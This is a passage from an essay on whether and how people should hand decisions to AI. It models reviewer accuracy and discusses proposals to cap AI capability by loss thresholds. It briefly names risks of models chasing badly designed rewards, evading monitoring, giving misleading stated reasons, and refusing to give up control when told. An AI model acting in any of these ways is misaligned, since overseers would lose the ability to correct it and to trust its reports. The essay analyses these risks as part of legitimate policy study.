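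$$(1-a)\,c > a\,f, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{c}{f} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

The table shows the results over 10,000 decisions for a hypothetical reviewer who catches 60 percent of wrong answers and reverses 4 percent of right ones.

| Machine alone | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net change | With the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% right | 600 | 360 | +240 | 92.4% |
| 95% right | 300 | 380 | −80 | 94.2% |
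| 99% right | 60 | 396 | −336 | 95.6% |

The reviewer is equally careful in every row, but stops helping once the machine is right more than 93.75 percent of the time. To improve on a machine that is right 99 percent of the time, a reviewer would have to be more than 99 times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one. Reviewers with the same error rates as the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study would improve only a system that was right less than about 72 percent of the time.

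A reviewer who is good at the job can still make the machine's results worse. If a reviewer alone is right 80 percent of the time and a machine 90 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on 26 cases in 100, and the machine will be right in 18 of them. A reviewer who overrules the machine every time they disagree lowers accuracy from 90 to 80 percent. To help, the reviewer has to recognise some of the other eight cases, which usually takes information that the machine lacks. The child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania had such information because they had heard the caller.

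The threshold changes when one kind of error does more harm than the other. If a missed cancer does 20 times as much harm as a needless second scan, a reviewer who orders extra scans against the machine's advice does good as long as more than 1 in 21 of them finds a cancer. A supporter of handover can answer that the hospital should set the machine to weigh the two harms the same way, and it would then order more scans itself. That works if the hospital knows how much worse a missed cancer is and can state it.

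Organisations could measure this themselves, but they often don't see what would have happened if they had decided differently. A bank that overrules its system and refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Where the stakes are low, the bank could let the system's answer stand in a random sample of the cases its staff wanted to reverse, then count how many turned out badly.

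### Keeping the power to overrule at a price

People can accept every number above and still want humans to make the final decisions. Ball argues that the right to choose one's own path has never depended on being the wisest. Citizens don't lose their standing because a neighbour has better judgement, and Ball sees no reason why they should lose it because a machine is cleverer. In a reply to Axios, Amodei compares government by AI to autocracy, whose defenders have claimed since ancient Greece that it makes better or faster decisions. Amodei doubts that claim, but says that even if it were true, people should not trade legitimacy and self-determination for efficiency.

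Ball also argues that humans should have primacy because they built civilisation and it therefore belongs to them. This argument seems weaker than the one about citizens. A newborn has built nothing but still has full standing, and Ball grants that machines trained on nearly all of the written record are in some sense heirs to it too.

The argument from standing is a reason to protect people's say over their own lives and government. It doesn't require them to do every job themselves. For example, a patient who lets a surgeon operate hasn't given up any rights. Amodei similarly distinguishes AI that runs the world from AI that drives a car or designs a drug. He often favours the second kind, but he wants limits on AI that builds its own successors without meaningful human supervision.

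The harder problem is how people would keep a meaningful power to overrule AI. Ball admits that it is difficult to describe how humans stay in charge alongside vastly superhuman machines, and thinks most attempts rely on denying what AI can do. A legislature may keep the right to reject an AI's budget, but if every past rejection has made things worse, it will probably stop using that right and end up in the position of the child king.

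### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

One way to avoid that position is not to build machines so far ahead of people. On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the industry set evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that developers have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each successive threshold. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes their reason, which is that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender that control.

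Someone who favours handover might ask why people need to control an AI that already wants what they want. An analogy by Ajeya Cotra, which AI Impacts also quotes, suggests that people may be unable to tell whether it does. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Some candidates may be honest, but the child can't tell which. Limiting the gap keeps people closer to the level at which they can judge the AI they would hand decisions to.

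The limit needs a measure, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, alongside other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, sets out the case in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Before a language model learns to follow instructions or solve problems, it trains on a huge body of text by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. Log-perplexity, also called loss, measures how well it predicts $N$ tokens of text that it has not seen:

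$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower score is better, and a model that gave every correct token a 50 percent chance would score 0.69. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's test and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree not to cross a first limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for instance with a successor to today's methods of reading a model's reasoning.

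Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). But loss does not measure what models learn in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which they learn to write code and solve scientific problems. ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures Kaplan used, which compare loss with a general index of capability.

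| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warns that developers could game the measure, and that capping the first stage of training would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach models to chase scores.

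These figures rule out loss as the only measure. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* adds that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss although they are almost three years apart. Pachocki had conceded much of this. He acknowledged, among other weaknesses, that loss misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning and that laboratories test on different data. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, which nobody else can use. Kaplan would instead combine several checks, including capability tests on finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and auditors who work inside the companies. He would also have companies wait before using a new model to develop its successor.

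Altman and Brockman want to limit how far models get ahead of people, but none of these measures records that gap. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did not name a first threshold or date. Altman says the limits could rise as human capabilities grow, so teaching people what machines know would in principle allow stronger machines. Progress might be slow, judging by Go, where professionals have improved by studying with superhuman programs but remain far weaker than the programs.

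### Institutions that set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan reject the choice between the status quo and a superintelligence that remakes society. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they argue that its effects will arrive as fast as people and organisations change. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They want institutional reform, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

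In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told machine-learning researchers in July that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He urged them to set clear boundaries on what they leave to AI, because simply accepting that it will do much of their work would provoke an even stronger political backlash. On this view, organisations hand over decisions one rule or contract at a time, and can do so well or badly.

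Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi go further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026). They think it is a mistake to treat large models as agents in the making, and compare them instead to markets and bureaucracies, which reorganise relations among people. They wrote in May, and their description of models as only loosely approximating human reasoning fits poorly with the proofs of that autumn. The comparison is still useful because people already live under systems that nobody fully understands or controls, and have spent two centuries building courts, unions and regulators to contest them.

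Mathematics and weather forecasting give the institutional view some support. Mathematicians could accept machine-made proofs within days because Lean checks them. The National Hurricane Center waited a full season before adding DeepMind's model to some of its averages, because only a season of storms could show how good it was. The main difficulty is Ball's argument about competition, since a company may lose its customers while it works out how to review its AI properly, whereas hurricane forecasters have no rival that can put them out of business for being careful.

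### What accuracy cannot settle

Suppose an AI predicts that a lower speed limit would save three lives a year in a city and add 200,000 hours to its residents' travel time. Even if the prediction is correct, it doesn't determine whether the city should lower the limit. Under a principle that AI researchers drew up in 2017, people should make that kind of choice. They should decide whether and how to delegate decisions to AI, and AI should serve objectives that humans have chosen. Conn (2017), in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, illustrates the principle with a driver who gladly lets a phone choose the route but not the destination.

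A defender of handover can reply that AI may identify people's goals more accurately than their politicians do. Parekh describes one of Alexander's scenarios, a "Parliament of Angels" in which every person has an AI representative that votes as they would if they had thousands of hours to study each issue. That might represent residents more faithfully than a council does. But people often work out what they want by arguing about it, and they would have no occasion to argue if their AI representatives predicted the outcome for them.

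Responsibility is easier to reconcile with delegation. Someone has to answer for a harmful decision, compensate the victims and change the practice, but that person need not have made the decision. Utah's contract with Nolla already stops the company from disclaiming liability in its terms of service. A named company with money at stake probably ensures accountability better than a reviewer who approves hundreds of outputs a day and takes the blame for errors they had little chance of catching. An AI could also keep fuller records than a human official, though these would help an inquiry only if its stated reasons reflected how it actually reached the decision.

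*Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that nobody voted to build AI that could replace people, and that a democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build it. It also quotes Amodei saying in February that he wouldn't yet give representative governments input into the principles Anthropic trains its AI on, because legislation is so slow. Amodei rejects this kind of efficiency argument when others use it to defend rule by AI. The other side replies that voters could consent to a handover, as they do in Alexander's story of an elected AI president. But one election can't give later voters' consent unless they can vote the AI out.

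So a good deal depends on whether people can take a decision back. Suppose leaving some class of decisions to an AI brings a benefit of 2 units a year for 20 years if its goals are right, but does 50 units of harm a year if they are subtly wrong, and the chance of that is 5 percent. If the handover is permanent, the expected result is

$$0.95\times 40-0.05\times 1000=-12.$$

If people can notice the problem and end the arrangement after one year, it is

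$$0.95\times 40-0.05\times 50=35.5.$$

The AI is equally good in both cases, but being able to reverse the handover makes it worth the risk when it otherwise wouldn't be. It also gives people a chance to correct mistakes about goals, responsibility or consent.

AI might also be better than human rulers at giving up power. Rulers often refuse to leave office, but developers may be able to train AI systems that reliably give up control when told to. The AI Futures Project compares the risk that these systems won't do so to the risk a charity's board takes when it hires a brilliant chief executive it may be unable to fire. The board could find this out only by trying, when it might be too late.

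People may be unable to manage without an AI, even an obedient one, if they have lost the skills, closed the old offices and stopped collecting the information they would need. A hospital could test this by switching its AI off for a day it chooses, with extra staff on hand. If the staff can't run the wards that day, the hospital has already lost the ability to take back the decisions it handed to the AI, even though nobody there decided to give that ability up.
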